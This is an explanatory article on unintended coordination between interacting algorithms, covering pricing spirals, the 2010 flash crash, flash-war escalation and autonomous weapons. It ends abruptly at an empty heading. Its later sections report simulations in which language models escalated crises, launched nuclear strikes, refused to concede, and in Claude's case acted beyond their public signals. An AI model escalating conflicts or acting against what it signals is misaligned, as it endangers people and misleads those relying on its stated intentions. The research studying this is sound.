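# Unintended coordination between interacting algorithms in military systems, healthcare and insurance

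## What unintended coordination between algorithms is

Unintended coordination occurs when separately run computer systems follow a stable joint pattern of behaviour that no designer or operator chose. The systems may be as simple as a one-line pricing formula or as complex as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and to act through software tools. The pattern can arise without any messages between the systems, either because each system's output changes the conditions under which the others operate or because they all respond in the same way to the same input.

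A multi-agent system is a set of two or more algorithms or AI agents whose actions affect each other, whether or not anyone built them to work together. Many such systems are already part of ordinary business. Sellers' pricing programs track rivals' prices, and insurers' software reviews claims produced by hospital billing software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced AI agents are still fairly rare but already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. They also point out that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, so the systems' joint behaviour is often first really tested after deployment.

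The definition excludes any pattern that somebody chose. If the managers of two insurers agree to load the same minimum premium into their software, they have formed an ordinary cartel, even if the software carries out the agreement automatically. A drone swarm's even spread over a search area is also excluded, because its designers intended it.

The definition also excludes the breakdown of a single system. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe how a technician at the US trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to a company server on 1 August 2012. The firm's software then failed to record that orders had been completed and kept placing them again, losing the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. Other traders' algorithms were active in the market, but the software would have sent the same orders without them. A rough test is whether the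 behaviour persists when the other systems are replaced with ones that do not react. If it does, the problem lies in one system.

"Stable" here means that the relation between the systems stays the same, even if the numbers change. For example, a price that rises by the same percentage every day follows a stable pattern even though it never settles. The best-known small example of unintended coordination follows this kind of pattern.

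### The $23 million book and loop gain

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon in April 2011 to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two new copies from $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were both established businesses with thousands of customer ratings. The next day both new copies were priced near $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57.

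Eisen compared the prices over the following days and worked out the two rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. His explanation of the sellers' reasons is a plausible guess, but the rules fit the prices whether or not it is right. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook probably had no copy and counted on its better reputation to attract a buyer, after which it would buy profnath's copy and keep the 27% difference.

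Each rule makes commercial sense, but together they multiply. If bordeebook's price today is B, profnath's next price is 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 times that:

B × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ B × 1.2684

The price therefore grew by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Chiodo and Müller give profnath's factor as 0.9963, which would make the price grow by a factor of 1.2659 a day. Eisen's post and a contemporary account in The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) both give 0.9983, and the recorded prices support that figure. It makes the daily factor 1.2684, and eight rounds of growth at that rate, starting from $3,536,675.57, end within about fifty dollars of the peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. Eight rounds at 1.2659 would have ended near $23.3 million.

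The product of the two factors is the loop gain, the amount by which the two systems together amplify a move in one full round of responses. The moves grow if the gain is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The price spiral depended on both sellers' factors. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen every day. In other settings, the systems respond to a departure from normal, such as an extra patrol or an unusually large order. If the gain is below 1, each response is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out.

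Loop gain determines the growth per round, and the speed of the systems determines how many rounds run before a person looks. The Amazon booksellers repriced once a day, so people had weeks to notice. Chiodo and Müller calculate that at ten repricings a second, the price of a $20 book would pass $2 million in about five seconds and the annual output of the United States in under twelve.

The spiral ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's, so its formula was evidently still running and profnath's change alone had been enough to stop the spiral. If profnath had then gone back to its old rule, the price would have passed $23 million again in 51 days.

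### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and collision

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI systems by how far the systems' objectives overlap and whether people want them to cooperate. The three types are miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to align their actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Such a failure counts as unintended coordination when the same conflicting conventions cause it repeatedly, but not when it results from a chance misunderstanding.

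Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. A war fits this definition, and so does the overfishing of a lake. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested had a survival rate of only 54%; in the other runs the agents used up the resource.

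An escalation spiral, in which each side's automated or AI-advised response prompts a stronger response from the other, is a conflict in this sense. It counts as coordination even though the two sides are trying to defeat each other, because the word refers to how their actions fit together. Each move follows from the opponent's last one, and neither side selected the overall sequence.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically in a market where customers depend on competition. The word usually implies secret dealings, but Hammond and colleagues do not require intent, because it is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program and because a pricing system may learn that high prices are profitable even though its developers never asked for this. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message. This counts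 as unintended coordination if no designer or operator chose the result, so price-fixing arranged by managers is excluded.

Hammond and colleagues mention the fly book case in their discussion of collusion, but by their own definitions the case is closer to conflict. At $23 million neither seller could expect a sale, and both would have done better with a lower price. High prices alone are a poor sign of collusion, because it also matters whether the sellers gain from them.

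Chiodo and Müller base their definition on visibility rather than incentives. They use "algorithmic collision" to mean a harmful interaction between algorithms in a shared environment, often where the algorithms have no information about each other and their operators don't know what else is running. In one of their hypothetical cases, several power companies each program their customers' car chargers and appliances to switch on when demand is lowest. They all calculate that this is at about 2 a.m., and the simultaneous surge destabilises the grid. The programs switch devices on at the same time because they make the same calculation from the same information. They don't react to each other, so there is no feedback loop whose gain could be measured.

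Collision is in some respects a wider idea than unintended coordination. It includes one-off accidents, such as two self-driving cars swerving into each other, and Chiodo and Müller also apply it to the software inside Knight Capital. They treat collusion as a separate but related subject, a form of collision in which systems intentionally break rules. Collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the term does not require intent.

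*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives an older, narrower definition. It describes a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition requires neither malice nor explicit coordination. It covers the booksellers but not successful tacit collusion, because there the sellers profit and their customers bear the loss.

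### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

If someone had tested the two booksellers' programs separately, each against a rival with a fixed price of $40, Profnath's program would have set a price of $39.93 every day and bordeebook's $50.82, and both would have passed. The gain of 1.2684 arises only when the two programs react to each other, so no test of one program against a rival that never reacts could have revealed it.

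Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their guide deals with agents inside a single organisation, so the problem can arise even when one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. For example, the HR, IT and finance departments may each automate their own work sensibly and still produce a joint result that none of them planned.

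Two recent papers turn this observation into formal results. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) treats an agent as a set of capabilities, together with rules by which some capabilities lead to others. For example, if a safe opens only with both a key and a code, an agent with the key and an agent with the code can open it together, but neither can open it alone. The proof that combining safe agents can create a danger needs only three capabilities and one rule that requires two of them together to reach the third. It also shows why the common kind of risk map that links capabilities only in pairs misses the problem. Such a map must either show that the key alone opens the safe, which is false, or show no link, which hides the danger. The paper acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and says it matters because of its implications for agents that their developers approve one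 component at a time.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also find that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group, and they argue that even a single agent is hard to certify. Their basic construction is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. Real agents have limited memory, so an answer exists in principle, but a tester who can only watch the agent may have to check a number of situations that grows exponentially with the length of the agent's context.

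These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often real billing, pricing or military systems go wrong together. Estimating that requires evidence from those domains.

The number of combinations is a more practical obstacle. N systems can form ½ × (N² − N) pairs, which means 1 pair for two systems, 190 for twenty and 780 for forty. Doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Chiodo and Müller argue for registers and licences on the same basis, because dealing with half of the systems removes about three quarters of the interactions.

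The formula overstates the work in that it counts many pairs that never interact, but it also leaves out larger groups, which add to the work. If the safe in the example above also needed a fingerprint, three agents could open it together even though no two could, and twenty systems form 1,140 groups of three.

### The paths by which it arises

The booksellers' programs became coordinated by reacting to each other. Decision-makers who share a tool can also make the same mistake at the same moment without any contact. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse when the cause is a similar underlying model. A system can also change the data that it or another system relies on. In Manheim's example, a program predicts more crime in certain districts, so the police send more patrols there. The patrols record more crime, and the new records enter the program's training data as confirmation.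 Reid and colleagues also warn of conformity bias in groups of language-model agents, where agents that were supposed to check each other's errors independently reinforce them instead.

Several of these paths can operate at once, and the evidence for each comes from a different field.

| Path | How the joint pattern forms | Best-documented domain |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction loops | Each system answers the other's last move, and a loop gain above 1 makes the moves grow | Financial markets, including the 2010 flash crash |
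| Contests | Each side adopts stronger tools because the other side has done so | Hospital billing and insurers' review of claims |
| Learned pricing | Pricing programs adapt to each other until high prices persist | Retail petrol in Germany |
| Shared tools | Competitors or decision-makers rely on one vendor or on similar models | Rental housing, where competing landlords use the same pricing software |
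| Altered data | One system changes the people or records on which another system relies | Clinical prediction in hospitals |
| Group agreement | Agents copy or confirm one another until they converge | Experiments with groups of language-model agents |

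## Automated weapons and warning systems reacting to each other

Reaction loops are best documented in financial markets, but they could do far more harm in a war, where each move is an attack or a preparation for one. Two automated systems can escalate a conflict through an ordinary chain of sensor readings and responses.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, each with automated air defences. A surveillance drone from the northern navy drifts off course towards a southern ship. The ship's software compares the drone's speed and heading with stored profiles and classifies it as a probable attacker. This automatically switches on the ship's fire-control radar, which guides missiles to a target. The northern ships detect the radar beam, and their software classifies it as preparation for a missile launch, because it usually is. The northern ships jam the radar and launch armed drones,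 so the southern system now has several real threats to classify.

The northern software has no information about why the southern ship switched on its radar, and a defensive measure often looks the same from outside as the start of an attack. Each round also makes the original mistake harder to discover. The first drone was harmless but the armed drones are not, so an officer who checks the latest warning will find that it is correct.

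### Loop gain in an arms race and in a battle

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who also studied the causes of war, developed the best-known mathematical model of this kind of loop in the 1930s. He applied it to countries that build up arms over several years. If x and y are two countries' levels of armament, his equations give the rate at which each level changes:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

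dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

In the equation for x, the reaction term, k·y, means that the country adds arms faster the more its rival has. The restraint term, a·x, represents the cost and fatigue of keeping a large force, which slow the build-up as the force grows. The grievance term, g, represents the ambitions or resentments that would lead the country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The equation for y describes the rival in the same way, with constants l, b and h.

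The build-up grows without limit if k × l is greater than a × b, meaning the two reactions together outweigh the two restraints. This is the loop gain condition in another form. If y stays fixed, x settles at (k·y + g)/a, so each extra unit of y adds k/a units to x. Likewise, each extra unit of x adds l/b units to y. A full round therefore multiplies a change by (k/a) × (l/b), which is above 1 when k × l is greater than a × b.

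For example, let a, b, g and h all equal 1. If k and l are both 0.8, each country settles at an armament level of 5, five times the level it would choose if it ignored the other. If k and l are both 1.1, they never settle. Grievances raise the level at which the countries settle, if there is one, but are not part of the condition for a runaway.

An exchange between weapon systems works the same way, one round at a time. The table shows ten full exchanges after an initial move of size 100, on any scale of intensity.

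| Exchange | Loop gain 1.2 | Loop gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 144 | 64 |
| 3 | 173 | 51 |
| 4 | 207 | 41 |
| 5 | 249 | 33 |
| 6 | 299 | 26 |
| 7 | 358 | 21 |
| 8 | 430 | 17 |
| 9 | 516 | 13 |
| 10 | 619 | 11 |

The rules behind the two columns are similar. The gain is 1.2 when each side answers with about 10% more force than it received, because 1.095 × 1.095 ≈ 1.2, and 0.8 when each side answers with about 11% less. A commander reviewing a single response might not notice the difference, but after ten exchanges the escalating conflict is almost 58 times as intense as the other.

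As with the booksellers, the time between rounds determines whether people can step in. Suppose that the gain is 1.2 and that officers need five minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt. If each exchange takes an hour, they can stop the first one. If each takes 30 seconds, ten exchanges pass before the order, and the fighting becomes about six times as intense. If each takes a second, there is time for 300 exchanges, but both sides would run out of weapons long before the order arrived.

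Most fighting cannot go that fast, because missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take hours to move. The defence analyst Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020, sorts military systems partly by whether they leave time for a person to decide. Programs that counter cyberattacks and systems that shoot down rockets fired at a vehicle leave no time for this, while command software that combines battlefield data usually does.

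### The flash crash and the five-second pause

The fear of a "flash war" between automated forces comes from an event in the US financial markets on 6 May 2010. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* describes how the main share indices, already down more than 4% that afternoon, fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

A single large sale triggered the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to protect an existing investment by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

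High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought some of these contracts and then sold them. They also traded contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume and so sped up the selling program. The economist Kyle concludes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this loop made the sale faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

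A loop can amplify a disturbance in this way without making it grow indefinitely. If each extra contract sold led to m contracts of trading within the minute, the program would sell 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute. On this path alone, the gain would exceed 1 only if m exceeded about 11. Falling prices separately added to the pressure by leading other traders to sell or withdraw.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained in the E-mini market. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers had returned and prices stabilised.

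According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The pause had interrupted the traders' reactions to each other long enough for buyers to place orders, but it had not stopped the program that started the selling.

The timing supports the view that the pause ended the fall. The pause came exactly when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, and the rebound began then, according to slides from the SEC (2010). However, it is impossible to tell from one event what would have happened without the pause. The pause also did not protect the whole market. A second shortage of buyers, this time for individual shares, began at about the same time.

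### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this history to war in Foreign Policy (2018). He pointed out that stock markets have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that each military has to speed up to keep pace with its rivals, until the interactions are so fast that people struggle to control them.

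In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled weapons to predict an arms race in autonomous weapons, with a greater risk of escalation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists unintended escalation through rapid AI-enabled decisions among the main security risks.

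The danger may begin before any shooting. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, discusses how a government that expects a conventional war to move very fast may fear losing before its leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. In response, it could adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed) or authorise commanders in advance to fire. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if no AI system controlled a nuclear weapon. In remarks summarised by NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz called the effect of conventional autonomous weapons on crises a potentially "large risk", compared with "some risk" from automating early warning.

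Requiring a person to approve every attack may not help much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* gives the example of an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several defensive options. Commanders with minutes to respond could not verify the report, so they would probably rely on the system's judgement. If the system's goal is to win the battle, it may always favour escalation. Each side then does better by escalating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither escalated.

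The same article overstates the role of fast trading programs in the flash crash. It calls high-frequency trading algorithms the primary drivers and puts the fall at over 9% in five minutes, which is close to the official figures for the whole day's fall. Kyle argues that high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. He says the crash also required a very large order from a trader whose program ignored the price. A flash war might similarly need a serious human misjudgement to start.

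War differs from markets in several ways, and most of the differences make war look worse. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no central body can halt both sides of a battle. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that treaties could require every side's weapons to pause when a measure of how fast the conflict is growing passes a threshold. It concedes that an aggressor might exploit this by staying below the threshold. In markets, a falling price also eventually attracts buyers, and most of the lost value came back the same afternoon. Deaths in battle cannot be reversed, and they create pressure to retaliate.

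Other differences make a flash war less likely. Apart from cyber operations, most military moves involve physical objects that take time to travel. Opposing weapons also interact far less often than trading programs do, so a feedback loop has fewer chances to start, though engineers also have fewer chances to find it in advance.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

In a wargame published in 2020, the American research institute RAND explored whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed, as lead author Yuna Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The scenario was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons.

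In Fukuda's account of the game, after China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China watched without responding.

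China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then fired missiles at the Japanese and US fleets, causing damage and casualties, and the fleets withdrew out of range. The US side said that if play had continued, it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

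Before the game, Wong and her colleagues had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care. She says the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature". A side may respond to the loss of ten drones with restraint and to the loss of one crew with a major attack, so a loop that was dying out can suddenly start to grow. A model with a fixed gain cannot represent this change.

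RAND's summary of the study reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda's account of the moves contains little evidence of this. He attributes the escalation to the confusing behaviour of China's AI and to the low psychological barrier to attacking uncrewed targets. The Japanese and US players themselves decided to sink the submarine, and fully autonomous missile defences led to no exchange.

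The study also examines how the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is in danger. Escalation is less likely when people decide and machines do most of the fighting, because people can hold back and the losses are easier to accept. It is much more likely when machines decide and people are in danger. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one.

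One game with human players mainly shows how those players expect a conflict to develop, and Fukuda warns that the outcome depends on who takes part. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a larger test, a set of crisis simulations run as a randomised trial in 2023. Varying the level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategy. The trial studied how people act when they are unsure how much AI a rival uses, so its results apply more to human crisis decisions than to two machines responding directly to each other.

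### False alarms and the Patriot shootings

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of two opposing automated systems driving each other into escalation. Horowitz writes that AI has entered the nuclear domain too recently to judge its effects empirically. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about cyber operations, where exchanges may be fastest and governments disclose least. The best-known military failures involve one side's automated system and the people operating it.

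*Machine Failing* (2024) notes that accidents with computerised early-warning systems produced numerous near-misses during the Cold War. In 1983 the Soviet Oko system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to make the same call. Such a system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

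Another Soviet system, Perimeter, came closer to responding automatically. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and received no reply from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017), killing all three airmen aboard. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army originally wanted Patriot as a defence against aircraft, and the system later gained the ability to intercept other targets. In both shootings, Patriot classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators, who had very little time, did not correct the mistake.

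The Patriot shootings show that an automated system can misclassify a target and that having people present may not be enough to stop it. They were not an escalation spiral, because the aircraft had not threatened the batteries and no opposing system fired back. In a briefing on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) listed the shootings alongside flash crashes as experience to learn from. He also warned that the same failure can occur across many systems. If every battery runs the same software, a misleading signal could cause all of them to make the same error.

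### Drone swarms and the weapons in use by late 2026

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, so one person can direct many of them. The simplest swarms have a rule for dividing up targets. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times, traces a version of this rule to Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. When several Brimstones are fired together, each takes the next target on a list ranked by importance.

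Each of Russia's V2U attack drones has a wing colour that marks its place in the order. If a drone misses its target, the one behind attacks it instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the order by mistake, and the drones behind it then move up too. If the third of five drones moves up to the second target, the fourth moves up to the third target and the fifth to the fourth. Two drones then attack the second target and none attacks the fifth.

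Only one drone in this example made an error, and the two behind it followed the rule correctly. The error stays the same size as it passes down the line, so a longer line puts more drones out of place. A swarm is a borderline case of unintended coordination, because one force runs all the drones and the designers intended them to follow each other, but not to repeat one drone's mistake.

In a September 2026 article in Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both use drones with AI that recognises targets, navigates or guides the last part of the flight, but these seem to be a small share of the millions the two sides have deployed. In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had chosen the station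 as the target area, and the onboard software picked the exact point to hit.

A few weapons can select and attack targets without an operator after launch. Russia reportedly fielded one of them, the V2U, in early 2025. Variants recovered late that year lacked the external communications equipment an operator would need to control them. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it.

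Drone swarms were still small in the spring of 2026. The Ukrainian company Swarmer had reportedly used one scout and two bombers under a single operator in combat, and said it had tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of several dozen were two or three years away. These accounts describe attacks on vehicles, soldiers and buildings, not opposing autonomous drones adjusting to each other's moves, which a reaction loop would require.

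### How automation could slow or inform a crisis

Horowitz also presents the case against the flash war argument. An algorithm that detects a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time before impact, which may make them less likely to launch a hasty strike after a false warning. Automation slows the crisis down if they use the extra minutes to check the warning, but speeds it up if they use them to fire earlier.

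Horowitz adds that militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have good reasons to test automated systems strictly and to avoid handing them decisions about nuclear war. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. These reasons may matter less to countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Horowitz expects such countries to take more dangerous risks with AI.

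Jon Lindsay is more sceptical about machine-speed war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he jokes that it will always be ten years away. He points out that decades of new information systems have left militaries with more coordination problems and more drawn-out conflicts. Judging by the V2U, individual weapons have since moved closer to machine-speed war, but the war in which it flies has lasted more than four years.

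Automation can also make one side's responses more cautious. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or marked humanitarian sites. As in the booksellers' case, restraint on one side can be enough to stop a spiral. If a rival answers every move with 20% more force, a side can bring the gain below 1 by keeping its responses under 83% of what it receives. But the rival may take advantage of this restraint. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States used their machines in the less escalatory way, and China gained the initiative.

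## Language models advising opposing leaders in simulated crises

In the RAND game, people had to imagine how AI systems would behave in a crisis. Researchers have since given such decisions to language models and recorded their choices. Governments are mainly interested in using these models to analyse crises and recommend responses, but in the best-known experiments the models make the decisions. These simulations are the closest thing to direct observation of AI systems reacting to each other in a conflict.

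### How the experiments work

Each model receives a written briefing that gives it a role, usually the leader of a country, along with goals, a history and a description of its forces. The briefing also lists the permitted actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear war. On each turn, the model writes private notes and then picks one or more actions. The software reveals the moves only after every player has chosen, then works out their effects and adds both to the next turn's briefings.

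The players see each other's past actions and messages but not each other's private notes. A model therefore has to infer a rival's intentions from its actions, as the two navies' software had to in the strait.

Researchers measure escalation by giving each type of action a number. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used −2 for a de-escalating action, 0 for one that preserves the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A country that takes one de-escalating action, one act of posturing and one non-violent escalation in a turn scores 14. The gap between one score and the next doubles at each level, and it takes 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear attack.

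### Eight nations run by one model

Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional nations, named them after colours and modelled them loosely on real countries. In each simulation, the same language model ran all eight for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 27 actions and send any number of messages.

The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten simulations from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral scenario in which nothing had happened.

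All five models escalated early, even from the neutral start, where GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning in every case, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the early escalation and for the lack of any significant de-escalation later. The nations also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

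Nuclear attacks were rare, except with GPT-4-Base. From the neutral start, they made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions, compared with about 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one from any starting point.

The neutral start still included grounds for conflict. Orange was described as wanting its historic borders back by all available means, including military ones, and Red as not recognising Pink's independence. Average scores were also positive after the first turn, before any nation had seen another's move. A feedback loop cannot explain those first scores, so they must have come from the models' own tendencies or from the briefings.

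### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, staged longer contests between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

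On each turn, a model assessed itself and its rival, forecast the rival's next move, then publicly signaled its intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. On later turns, the rival could compare the signal with the action, using a record of the last five turns and a longer memory of the worst nuclear surprises.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs, adapted from the work of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models received only descriptions of the rungs, while the software used the rungs' numbers.

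| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion and a direct threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one on a military target to a campaign of several |
| 850 and 950 | Final ultimatums before an all-out nuclear attack |
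| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres |

The side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points won the game. In games with a deadline, the side ahead at the end won.

At least one side made nuclear warnings or threats in every game. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this figure counts any move at 450 or above. Since the moves at 850 and 950 are threats, some of these games may not have included an actual strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Claude reached 850 or higher in 64% of its games but never reached 1000.

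The threats seldom worked. The rival stepped down after 25% of moves at 125 or above. After moves at 450 or above, it did so 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all moves. Payne suggests that training may make models unwilling to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their credibility. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a model that made a concession while its rival kept fighting would have widened the gap between their moves and lost more territory. Some briefings also warned that the country would lose its allies if it backed down.

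#### The accidents

When a model chose a move at 125 or above, the software sometimes replaced it with one to three rungs higher, to represent a misunderstood order or a technical failure. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. The software told the model that the escalation was an accident, but showed its rival only the higher move. At 10% a turn, a side that makes ten nuclear-level moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

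The software's changes to the models' choices also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini on turn 19 of 20. It chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725), which it described in its notes as strictly limited to military targets. The software moved this choice up three rungs to all-out nuclear war (1000). In the other game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950), and the software moved it up one rung. Gemini started the third war deliberately.

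The two accidental wars are the clearest unintended outcomes in the tournament, because neither player chose them. They did not result purely from the models' interaction, since a random draw caused the final escalation. But the models' earlier moves determined how much harm an accident could do. A three-rung accident at 125 leads to a nuclear threat (350), whereas the same accident at 725 destroys a capital city.

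No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts raised the possibility. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. The assumption was reasonable against Claude, however, because Claude went further than its public signal in 60 to 70% of its moves above 200, far more often than accidents could explain.

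### The same decisions without an opponent

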